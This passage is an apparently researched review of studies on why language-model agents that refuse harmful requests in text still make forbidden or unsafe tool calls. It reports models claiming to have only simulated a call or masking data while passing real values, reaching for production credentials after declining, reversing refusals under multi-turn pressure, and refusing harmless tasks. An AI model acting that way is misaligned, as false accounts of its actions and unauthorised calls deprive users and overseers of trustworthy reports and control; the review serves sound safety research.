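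However, the researchers scored only the final message, which a model wrote after all its tool calls. The encouraging prompt told models to "Always call the relevant tools first to gather information before responding". A model that followed this instruction and then declined to pass on the private records it found would count as refusing in words while acting. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but argue that the call is still a violation because a real system would already have run the query. That is a reasonable definition of harm, but a refusal written after the call is weaker evidence that words and actions conflict at the moment of decision. In a third of the runs, the software also blocked forbidden calls and told the model so, and a message reporting the block could resemble a refusal.

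Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well mostly because it often made no tool calls. Under the neutral prompt, it made none in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, 24% of Claude's contained no forbidden call, compared with 11–15% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira infer that all six models reason about safety similarly poorly once they use tools. But a model that refuses a forbidden request should make no call, so this comparison leaves out most of Claude's successful refusals.

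The models could reason before acting, and some recognised the problem but went ahead anyway. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the prompt as an attempt to get around its safety guidelines and decided not to help. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. A keyword search classed 222 of 254 unsafe Claude runs the same way, though the researchers treat this share as approximate. GPT-5.2 sometimes masked personal data in its message but passed the real values to a tool.

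Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls come from partly separate decision processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the one for text. Their measurements are compatible with this "dual pathway" hypothesis but cannot test it, because they include no data on the models' internal computations.

### What each percentage counts

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool for fetching web pages. They then sent the models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address. The models fetched the page 1,274 times in about 2,070 attempts, and 33.6% of those calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. That timing makes it harder to explain the refusals as reactions to what the tool returned.

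This figure is a share of calls, including those with no accompanying text, so it can't be compared with the 79.3% for GPT-5.2, which is a share of refusals. About 428 turns contained both a refusal and a call, and the model made no call in about 800 attempts. If all of those 800 replies were refusals, roughly 35% of refusals came with a call. The true share must be higher, because some of those replies were harmful answers instead.

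Fetching a page is also a mild action, since the tool could only read, and the harm came from what the model wrote next. GPT-4o rated an average of 74.5% of the replies after a call as harmful. Models could still write harmful replies without making a call. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, but 67.2% of its replies were harmful because it often answered from memory.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three, with the same underlying request as a plain chat question, as a request to a model with tools, and as a more forceful request to a model with tools. Half the prompts were harmless. For the harmful ones, they defined the conditioned divergence as

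Δₘ = |{t ∈ T_R : unsafeₘ(t)}| / |T_R|

where T_R is the collection of sets in which the model refused the chat version, and unsafeₘ(t) means that it made an unsafe call in version m of the same set. Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so its divergence was 51.9%. Because the denominator includes only refused requests, a model can't score well or badly merely by refusing more or fewer of them in chat.

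The next table shows this divergence for all five models. The last column, calculated from the paper's overall rates, gives the rate for requests that the model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
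| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

A refusal in chat predicted safer behaviour with tools. In Llama and Gemma, the requests refused in chat led to unsafe calls about half as often as the others, but in Qwen3-14B the difference was small. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls reflects how seldom it used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

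Some of the unsafe calls came with an explicit denial. When a user asked Gemma 3 27B for a restricted legal file, the model wrote that it had only simulated the tool call and would not execute it, but its output contained an actual call with the option for privileged material turned on.

The three studies' main figures therefore answer different questions.

| Study | Out of these cases | Share with this outcome | Result |
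|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Runs that end in a text refusal | A forbidden call in the same run | 1.0–79.3% |
| Nawal and colleagues | Calls made on harmful requests | A text refusal in the same turn | 33.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Requests refused in chat | An unsafe call in a separate run with tools | 9.8–51.9% |

### Is it enough to show the model its tools?

A chat test and an agent test usually differ in several ways at once. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) found no violations without tools and violation rates of up to 85% with them. But *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study did not test a model that could see the tools but was told to reply in words.

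Rodríguez and colleagues added that condition. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a test set in which each task comes with matching mock functions, and presented them to eight open models in five ways:

1. Chat: the model has no tools and must answer in plain English.
2. Agent prompt: a system prompt describes the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, but there are none.
3. Tools shown: the prompt lists the tools, and the model must still answer in plain English.
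4. Tools shown with agent prompt: as before, but the system prompt also says to carry out requests through tool calls where possible.
5. Told to act: the request itself also asks for a tool call.

The request stayed the same throughout, and the researchers averaged over three wordings of the final instruction.

| Refusal rate | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools shown | Tools shown with agent prompt | Told to act |
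|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
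| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from the first condition to the last. The agent prompt had little effect by itself. Showing the model the tools, while still telling it to answer in prose, accounted for 23–62% of the total fall, or 35–88% when combined with the agent prompt. Refusal rates in chat were also a poor guide to the final rates. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-12B refused at similar rates in chat, but Gemma refused more than twice as often when told to act.

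In one case, a user wanted to tell clients where to meet for a drug handover. Qwen3-32B declined in chat, but when it had tools, it searched for a hotel, looked up the clients' addresses and emailed each of them.

However, the scoring method changed along with the condition. An AI judge read the replies in the first two conditions, while in the other three a program checked whether the model had called the relevant function, so the rates from the two groups don't measure quite the same thing. The AI judge was also imperfect. When a second judge rescored 40 replies from each model, the two judges agreed on 67.5–95% of them.

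The researchers' detailed results imply that the models also refused 23–61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests in chat, by the definition of refusal used in the table. These requests resemble the harmful ones and ask the model to do things that it cannot do without tools. Some of the refusals that disappeared when tools became available may therefore have had little to do with recognising harm.

A smaller experiment kept the system prompt the same with and without tools. In 250 scenarios, the models had to decide whether to send someone private information about a third person. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% when told to use the tool. The refusal rate fell by only 8 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B, and the fall for gpt-oss-20b was small enough to be due to chance. Changes in the system prompt therefore can't explain the large gaps, though the final instruction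 still differed.

The scoring problem affects agent tests more widely. The AgentHarm judge reproduced in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) checks the text of each message, and a single refusal makes the whole run count as refused. If a model refused in words but also completed the task, the score would record only the refusal.

### A smaller effect in larger and newer models

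Most of the evidence so far comes from small or older models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including larger ones such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though developers had released stronger models by December 2026. The models received harmful requests with an image and answered either directly or after using tools to zoom in, read text, label objects or run code. The same AI judge scored both kinds of answer.

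All 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without them. The increase was smallest for GPT-5.4, from 14.6% to 16.8%, and largest for GLM-5V-Turbo, from 38.7% to 51.3%. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5%.

Takehi and colleagues also tested whether the wording of their prompts was responsible. They gave five commercial models either a minimal or a structured prompt, with and without tools. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with the minimal prompt and 4.2 with the structured one, while switching prompts changed it by at most 0.5 points. The tools' output also seemed to matter little. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to a failure rate of 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for a real one.

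This design is cleaner than the others because it uses one judge and controls the wording separately. Its effect is much smaller than most of those Rodríguez and colleagues found. But the tools were harmless and the harm was in the final answer, so the results don't show how often newer models make forbidden calls.

Using tools also weakened refusals in the text, which bears on the dual pathway hypothesis. If tool use only bypassed a safety process that governs text, text refusals should have been as common with tools as without them.

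One possible reason is that tools change how the answer starts, which is the part safety training seems to affect most. Takehi and colleagues examined requests that a model refused both with and without tools. Without tools, 55.6% of the refusals began by declining directly and another 25.8% began with a safety concern. With tools, those shares fell to 37.4% and 10.3%, and more than half of the refusals began by describing the image. If a model's refusals depend on a familiar opening, a habit of reporting the tools' findings first could make refusal less likely. They also found more failures after more tool calls, which suggests that the original request may lose influence as the context grows.

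Reasoning does not seem to remove the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira's models had a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens and still made forbidden calls. Rodríguez and colleagues, by contrast, switched off their models' reasoning where they could, and Gupta and colleagues ran theirs without it.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might make a forbidden call because it fails to notice the harm once the request involves a tool, or because it notices and acts anyway. Rodríguez and colleagues looked for the difference in the models' activations at the last position before the reply. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and used the difference to define a direction:

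r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

If x is the activation for a new request, the dot product x · r indicates how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. The researchers measured how well this score separates harmful requests from harmless ones by the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. That probability is 0.5 if the score does no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

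The direction found in chat scored 0.81–0.95 on chat requests and 0.76–0.91 on requests with tools. Information about harm is therefore still present when requests include tools, much as it was in Struppek and colleagues' prefilling tests, where models wrote harmful reasoning and then refused.

The main difference was in how that information related to refusing. Suppose two requests have readings of 2 and 5. A model that refuses anything above 1 would refuse both, but if the threshold rises to 4, it refuses only the second. Rodríguez and colleagues defined the threshold as the reading at which a model refuses half the time, and found a similar pattern in all eight models. In chat, five of the models had a threshold below the reading of any harmful request in the set. With tools, every model's threshold was within the range of those readings. The effect was greatest for the lowest-reading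 third of harmful requests, which the models refused 43–98 percentage points less often with tools than in chat at matched readings.

This analysis assumes that a given reading means the same amount of harm in chat as in tool requests. That is uncertain, because the harm directions from the two settings were only partly aligned. Their cosine similarity was between 0.22 and 0.71, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

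The researchers also looked for neurons that contribute to the harm reading mainly in chat or mainly with tools. In all seven models that use all their weights for every token, resetting the chat neurons to their average on harmless requests reduced the reading in chat more than resetting the tool neurons did, and the reverse was true with tools. This gives the dual pathway hypothesis some support, but the separation was partial, and a similar test on attention heads, which move information between positions, gave no consistent result. The test measured the harm reading, not whether the model refused.

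Refusals with tools were also easier to break. For each model, the researchers took 8–12 requests that it had refused both with tools and in chat, and used an automated search to add text to them. Within 40 steps, the search overcame 92% of Qwen3-8B's refusals with tools and 25% of those in chat. The figures were 100% and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, and 20% and 0% for Gemma-4-12B. The search aimed for a tool call with tools and a compliant phrase in chat, so some of the difference may come from one target being easier to reach.

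### A good predictor but a partial cause

Gupta and colleagues also built a direction by subtracting average activations for harmless chat requests from those for harmful ones, but they call it the refusal direction. In all five models, it was fairly similar to a direction that separates refused from accepted harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.69–0.86.

The reading along this direction was lower with tools than in chat for every model except Llama-3.1-70B. A low reading also predicted unsafe calls. In random pairs of one request that led to an unsafe call and one that did not, the first had the lower reading 76–86% of the time, depending on the model. But 73–100% of the calls these models made on harmful requests were unsafe, so predicting an unsafe call was nearly the same as predicting any call.

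Gupta and colleagues interpret the lower reading as suppression of the refusal signal. Rodríguez and colleagues also found lower harm readings with tools in most models, but the shift along the harm direction was no larger than is typical for random directions. Tools may therefore change the activations in general, without specifically weakening the harm signal.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lower reading causes unsafe calls by overwriting it with the value from the matching chat request. If the reading were the only cause, all the unsafe calls should have disappeared.

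| Model | Unsafe calls that became safe | By making a safe call instead | By making no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Unsafe calls fell by more than half only in Gemma, which made few to begin with. In every model, most of the improvement came from making no call, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model makes a call than on how safe the call is.

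Adding more of the direction reduced unsafe calls further, but it also reduced tool use on harmless requests. At the strongest setting that left Qwen3-14B's output coherent, unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, and tool use on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%. Adding a small amount worked better in Mistral-7B, where unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% and harmless tool use did not fall.

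In some models, the direction may not control refusal. Removing it should make a model refuse less, as it did in Command R, where chat refusals fell from 68% to 33%. But in Qwen3-14B they rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma refused everything after a modified version of the removal. In every model except Command R, the direction also failed a standard check because removing it disturbed predictions on harmless text too much. The weak effect of restoring the reading could mean that refusal is only part of the explanation, or that the researchers had not isolated refusal properly.

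These results may not extend to agents that reason before acting. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that a written chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

### Training on refusals in words

None of this shows where the gap comes from. Rodríguez and colleagues note that it could come from pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training or tool-use training. Nawal and colleagues provide more direct evidence about fine-tuning, because they measured tool calls before and after it.

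They first showed that whether a model calls a tool already depends on what the user wants. When asked to summarise a page, the models fetched it 95–100% of the time. For harmful requests with the same web addresses, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Mistral-7B to 89.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The researchers then replaced parts of 147 harmful requests with neutral wording. Replacing the requested action, such as "explain how to produce", raised the call rate by 19 points on average. Replacing the harmful topic raised it by 8 points, and removing details such as "step by step" raised it by 7. The requested action also had the largest effect in three commercial models. Because these edits change both meaning and wording, they don't prove that the models responded to harm as such. But a model with no safeguards on its tool calls would have no obvious reason to react this way.

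Next, the researchers fine-tuned each of the seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. None of the training examples contained a tool or a tool call. If safety training on text affected only text, the rate of tool calls should have stayed the same.

It fell by 61.5 points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests that were not in the training data. These models still made 94.9–99.0% of the calls they should have made on harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using the tool.

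The same training damaged the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its call rate on harmless requests fell to 80.7%. Qwen2.5-7B repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on harmless requests. The researchers used one training recipe and one run per model, and describe the experiment as a pilot.

Cartagena and Teixeira claim in their subtitle that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls. This is too strong, because a few dozen plain-text refusals, the kind of phrase that Lin and colleagues classed as stylistic, were enough to change whether the three successful models acted. These models still made some harmful calls, though, and a written refusal does not confirm that a model made no call.

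## What happens over long agent runs?

A tool call is usually one step in a longer task. To fix a bug, an agent may search the code, open several files, edit one and run the tests before it reports back. The trajectory therefore alternates between text the model wrote, such as reasoning and tool calls, and text from elsewhere.

### A new opening at every turn

A long agent run can have dozens of openings instead of the single one in a chat reply. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) analysed 64 coding runs in which the agent wrote an average of 56 separate passages and about 17,000 tokens per run. Lin and colleagues found that token shifts shrink as a reply goes on, but they studied uninterrupted chat replies of a few hundred words, so we can't assume the finding holds for runs this long.

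Late in a chat reply, the base model continues from paragraphs in the aligned model's style, which makes the next word easier to predict. After a tool call, it continues from a file listing or web page that neither model wrote, followed by a formatting marker that starts a new turn. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues brought back refusals just by inserting such a marker deep into a harmful reply.

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that an agent's uncertainty about the next token rises sharply in the first 10–50 tokens after each tool call, and rises more after search results than after Python output. It did not compare the agent with a base model, so it does not show whether the two would disagree more at these points. They might, because *Nudging* found that in chat, base and aligned models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. *APPO* (2026) adds that high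 uncertainty at a token does not show that the choice of token changes the reasoning that follows.

Earlier actions in a run may instead narrow the gap between the base and fine-tuned models. After ten tool calls, even a base model would probably predict an eleventh, much as it continues a refusal that has already begun. The gap might therefore widen at the start of each turn and still narrow over the run. To test this, researchers would have to track position within the turn separately from position within the run.

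### Token measurements on agent runs

Light and colleagues made one direct measurement of this kind. In their training method, an agent attempts a coding task, writes an explanation of what went right or wrong, and then learns to predict the words of that explanation. Its reasoning and tool calls during the attempt serve only as context. The researchers updated Qwen3.5-4B once this way on 255 explanations, then compared the model's next-token distributions before and after the update at 1,085,552 positions in the 64 recorded runs.

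| Part of the run | Average KL divergence (in units of 0.0001 nats) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.72 |
| Other text | 3.13 |
| Tool-call arguments | 1.66 |
| Format delimiters | 0.44 |
| Tool-call syntax | 0.24 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) Fine-tuning changed reasoning most and formatting hardly at all. We would expect the opposite if it mainly taught a format. However, Qwen3.5-4B could already operate the tools, so it had little formatting left to learn.

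The divergence fell by only about a quarter over dozens of turns, from an average of 4.12 units in the first tenth of a run to 3.00 in the last tenth. The largest change at any single position, 0.78 nats, was on part of a variable name in a tool-call argument, which the agent was printing in a test script. This change probably had little effect on the task, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to its importance in agent runs, as it is in chat.

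Small changes also add up over a run. The average divergence per token was about 0.00031 nats, and

17,000 × 0.00031 ≈ 5.3 nats

The original model wrote the runs, so this sum estimates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole runs. The original model was typically about 200 times as likely as the updated one to write one of these runs word for word (e⁵·³ ≈ 200). This ratio compares exact wording, and many differently worded runs would fix the same fault. But Light and colleagues also found that outcomes changed. After ten updates, the agent solved 49.0% of 500 held-out coding tasks, up from 44.2%, even though no action was ever a training target. Nawal and colleagues' written refusals had likewise affected tool calls that were not in the training data.

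Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied a longer stretch of training, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool in up to five rounds. They measured how well the starting model could predict 200 of the trained agent's successful runs. Its average surprisal, −log P of the actual token, was 0.73 nats for search queries and 1.12 for reasoning. They infer that training mainly changed how the agent reasons about what it finds. But queries often repeat names from the question, so they may be easier for any model to predict. The comparison needs the starting model's surprisal on its own runs as a baseline.

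They also gave each model the other's search results and had it write the answer. Swapping either the searches or the reasoning raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about four points.

The study's main claim is that reinforcement learning gave the agent new abilities, whereas Zhang, Lu and colleagues had found no increase in the number of maths problems their model could solve given many attempts. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches, the starting model answered 77 correctly at least once and the trained agent answered 81, gaining five questions and losing one. The same comparison on maths problems, where the search training had no effect overall, showed three gained and three lost, so chance could explain much of the difference on the search questions. On a single attempt the trained agent was slightly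 less accurate, at 33.5% against 36.3%.

### The missing comparison

Both studies started from models that could already act as agents. Meng and colleagues did start from a pretrained model, but they used maths and science questions. Nobody seems to have published Lin and colleagues' comparison for agent runs, with base ranks from a purely pretrained model. Such an experiment could work as follows:

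1. An aligned agent carries out tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether a reservation exists in a database.
2. The base model receives each recorded run up to each position, including the tool results, and the researchers compute the base rank of the agent's next token.
3. They report the ranks separately for reasoning, tool names, arguments and the messages that describe what the agent is doing, both by turn and by position within the turn.
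4. They replace shifted tokens of one kind with the base model's choices, let the agent continue, and check the outcome. As a control, they replace the same number of tokens at random.

The last step would need live tools, because if a swap changes which file an agent opens, the recorded result no longer matches the call. A base model's token could also break a tool call's strict format, so researchers would have to count malformed calls separately from bad decisions.

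*Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic way to sort the tokens in agents' training data into reasoning and boilerplate. The researchers matched a small share of the responses with the wrong requests, fine-tuned a model on these mismatched pairs, and checked which tokens became easier to predict. The model could still learn formatting and stock phrases such as "Based on the user's request", because they suit almost any request. Tokens specific to a task did not become easier to predict, so the researchers classed them as reasoning. Giving the reasoning tokens more weight in training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four tool-use tests from 55.4 to 60.0.

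However, the method sorts tokens by predictability, and an important token can be predictable. Ye and colleagues note that an agent often copies the tool's name and inputs from the reasoning just before the call, so these could count as non-reasoning tokens. The tokens that specify the agent's action would then be in the same category as stock phrases.

### Risk over many steps

Even a small risk at each step can matter over a long run. If each step has a 1% chance of being unsafe and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe step in 50 is

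1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or about 39%. Real steps are not independent, partly because tasks differ. Suppose that one task in ten carries a 10% risk at every step and the others carry none. The average risk per step is still 1%, but only about 10% of runs will include an unsafe step.

Earlier steps in a run also affect later ones. Once an agent opens a private file, the contents stay in its context, where a later step could leak them. A refusal may end the run, while an error message may lead the agent to correct itself. Someone who adapts each request to the agent's last answer can raise the risk as the run goes on.

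Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, tested 13 models in simulated workplaces with 22 types of attack. Their data include more than 2,500 runs, with an average of 14.7 turns. Another AI model plays the user, usually starting with harmless requests and changing its approach when the agent refuses. Each run has one of five outcomes:

- Safe completion: the agent finishes a permitted task.
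- Correct refusal: it declines or blocks a forbidden action.
- Unsafe completion: it carries out or enables a forbidden action.
- Over-refusal: it declines something that the rules allow.
- Indeterminate: a technical failure prevents a clear result.

Runs are scored on what the agent did. If an agent says it shared a file, that counts only if the file's sharing settings changed, and a violation still counts when the agent's message is cautious. The table gives percentages of attack runs, except in the last two columns, which cover runs with a harmless task.

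| Model | Unsafe: 1 turn | Unsafe: 4 turns | Unsafe: 8 turns | Unsafe: full run | Correct refusal | Harmless task completed | Harmless task refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 78 | 94 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 67 | 72 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 74 | 91 | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 71 | 97 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 69 | 88 | 12 |
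| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 64 | 89 | 11 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 58 | 86 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 51 | 84 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 14 | 22 | 29 | 44 | 82 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 31 | 78 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 | 26 | 69 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 28 | 38 | 47 | 23 | 74 | 27 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 | 12 | 61 | 33 |

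Every model had more unsafe outcomes in longer runs, but the increase was slower than it would have been if every turn carried the same independent risk. GPT-4o failed in 5% of one-turn runs and 17% of eight-turn runs. With an independent 5% risk at every turn, it would have failed in 34% of eight-turn runs. When runs were repeated, GPT-4o failed in 23% of the combinations of scenario and attack on the first run, and in 51% at least once in ten runs. If every combination had carried the same independent risk, the 51% would have been 93%, so some combinations seem to be much riskier than others.

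The increase also doesn't show that an agent becomes less safe as a run gets longer, because in 14 of the 22 types of attack the pressure develops in stages, and the early turns may contain nothing to refuse. To measure the effect of length alone, one would make the same harmful request at turn 2 and at turn 20, with only harmless work beforehand. The attacker's ability to adapt did matter. When the simulated user could not see the agent's last response, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 22% to 11%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 4% to 1%.

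Some of the figures can't be exactly right, because Llama-3.3-70B's rates for completing and refusing harmless tasks add up to 107%, although a run can have only one outcome. The large differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than gaps of a few points.

### When a refusal doesn't last

Asif and colleagues also counted runs in which an agent refused a harmful request and later carried it out. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of attack runs, but 27% of those runs still ended in an unsafe action. The share of initially refused runs that ended in an unsafe action was 34% for Gemma 3 27B, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

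The strongest models did much better, at 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but these figures are less reliable. By this count, 4% of all Sol's attack runs went from a refusal to an unsafe action, but in the main results only 2% of its runs were unsafe in total. The figures for three other models have the same inconsistency.

In a single reply, a refusal at the start tends to determine the rest. In a long run, the user can answer a refusal with a new reason, and the agent has to decide again in a new turn, with the earlier refusal still in the context. An agent may also refuse only after it has made several tool calls, and refusing does not undo them.

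### Training on whole runs

Developers can train an agent on complete runs, so that training covers its intermediate actions as well as its final message. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) have the agent plan, optionally write a labelled safety check, and then either act or refuse. To refuse, the agent makes a tool call that ends the run, and it gives a reason in that call.

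For each training task, the agent produces four runs. GPT-4o compares every pair and chooses the safer and more appropriate run, or declares a tie. The main part of a run's reward is

R(i) = Σ P(i, j), summed over the other three runs j

where P(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers run i to run j, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. A run that beats two others and ties with the third scores 2.5. The reward also includes a bonus for correct formatting and a penalty for long turns. Because GRPO compares runs within a group, it would learn nothing if a simple pass-or-fail judge gave all four the same label. Comparing pairs can still separate them.

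The researchers trained four models and tested them on tasks from other collections. The last column gives the success rate of attacks that hide instructions in a tool's result.

| Model | Harm score (0 is best) | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Successful attacks through tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% |
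| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% |

The effect depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B became safer, while Phi-4, which had refused many harmless tasks, became more useful but less safe. Most of these results come from one training run per model, and results vary between runs. In six repetitions with Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 and the refusal rate for harmful tasks from 75% to 94%. All six runs improved on the untrained model, some only slightly.

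The labelled safety check had a large effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, the trained model refused only 59% of harmful tasks, fewer than in any of the six repetitions. After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the check in 72% of its turns, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote it in only 0.1%, because it kept its safety reasoning in its ordinary chain of thought. A token count limited to the labelled block would therefore miss nearly all of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's safety reasoning.

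Some models learned to refuse harmful tasks without further training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same instructions and refusal tool, they refused 92% and 91% of harmful tasks, up from none. They also began to refuse 19% and 24% of harmless tasks. The comparison probably overstates the change in GPT-5, whose harm score was only 0.11 beforehand. It may often have stopped or failed then without doing anything the test counted as a refusal.

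Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained an agent that operates a computer from screenshots, using a mouse and keyboard. They started from Qwen3.5-9B and collected 2,740 example runs. Of these, 2,199 show ordinary tasks, 460 show the agent avoiding a hazard such as a fake login page and then finishing the task, and 81 show refusals. To select the hazard examples, they required both success and safety at every step:

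r = r_task × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T

Here r_task is the score for completing the task, and sₜ is 0 if step t triggers a hazard and 1 otherwise. One unsafe step makes the product 0, even if the agent later repairs the damage.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model to imitate different mixtures of these runs, with the same number of training steps for each mixture.

| Training examples | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
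|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Training the agent to complete tasks did little for its safety. Adding the 81 refusals, about 3% of the examples, raised attack avoidance from 13.0% to 66.3%. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis would expect this kind of result, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model could already refuse and mainly learned when to stop. But the refusals changed how often the agent carried out harmful actions. They also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks, from 53.2% to 49.7% when the training included the hazard examples and from 49.0% to 48.5% when it did not.

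The safety measure counts any attack run that doesn't end in harm as safe, whether the agent refused, completed the task safely or got stuck. The hazard examples may therefore be more useful than their small effect on attack avoidance suggests. Replacing them with more refusals barely changed attack avoidance but cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 6.5 points.

In a second stage, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded only success on ordinary tasks. The completion rate rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, and attack avoidance fell by two points to 64.3%, so most of the safety gain remained.
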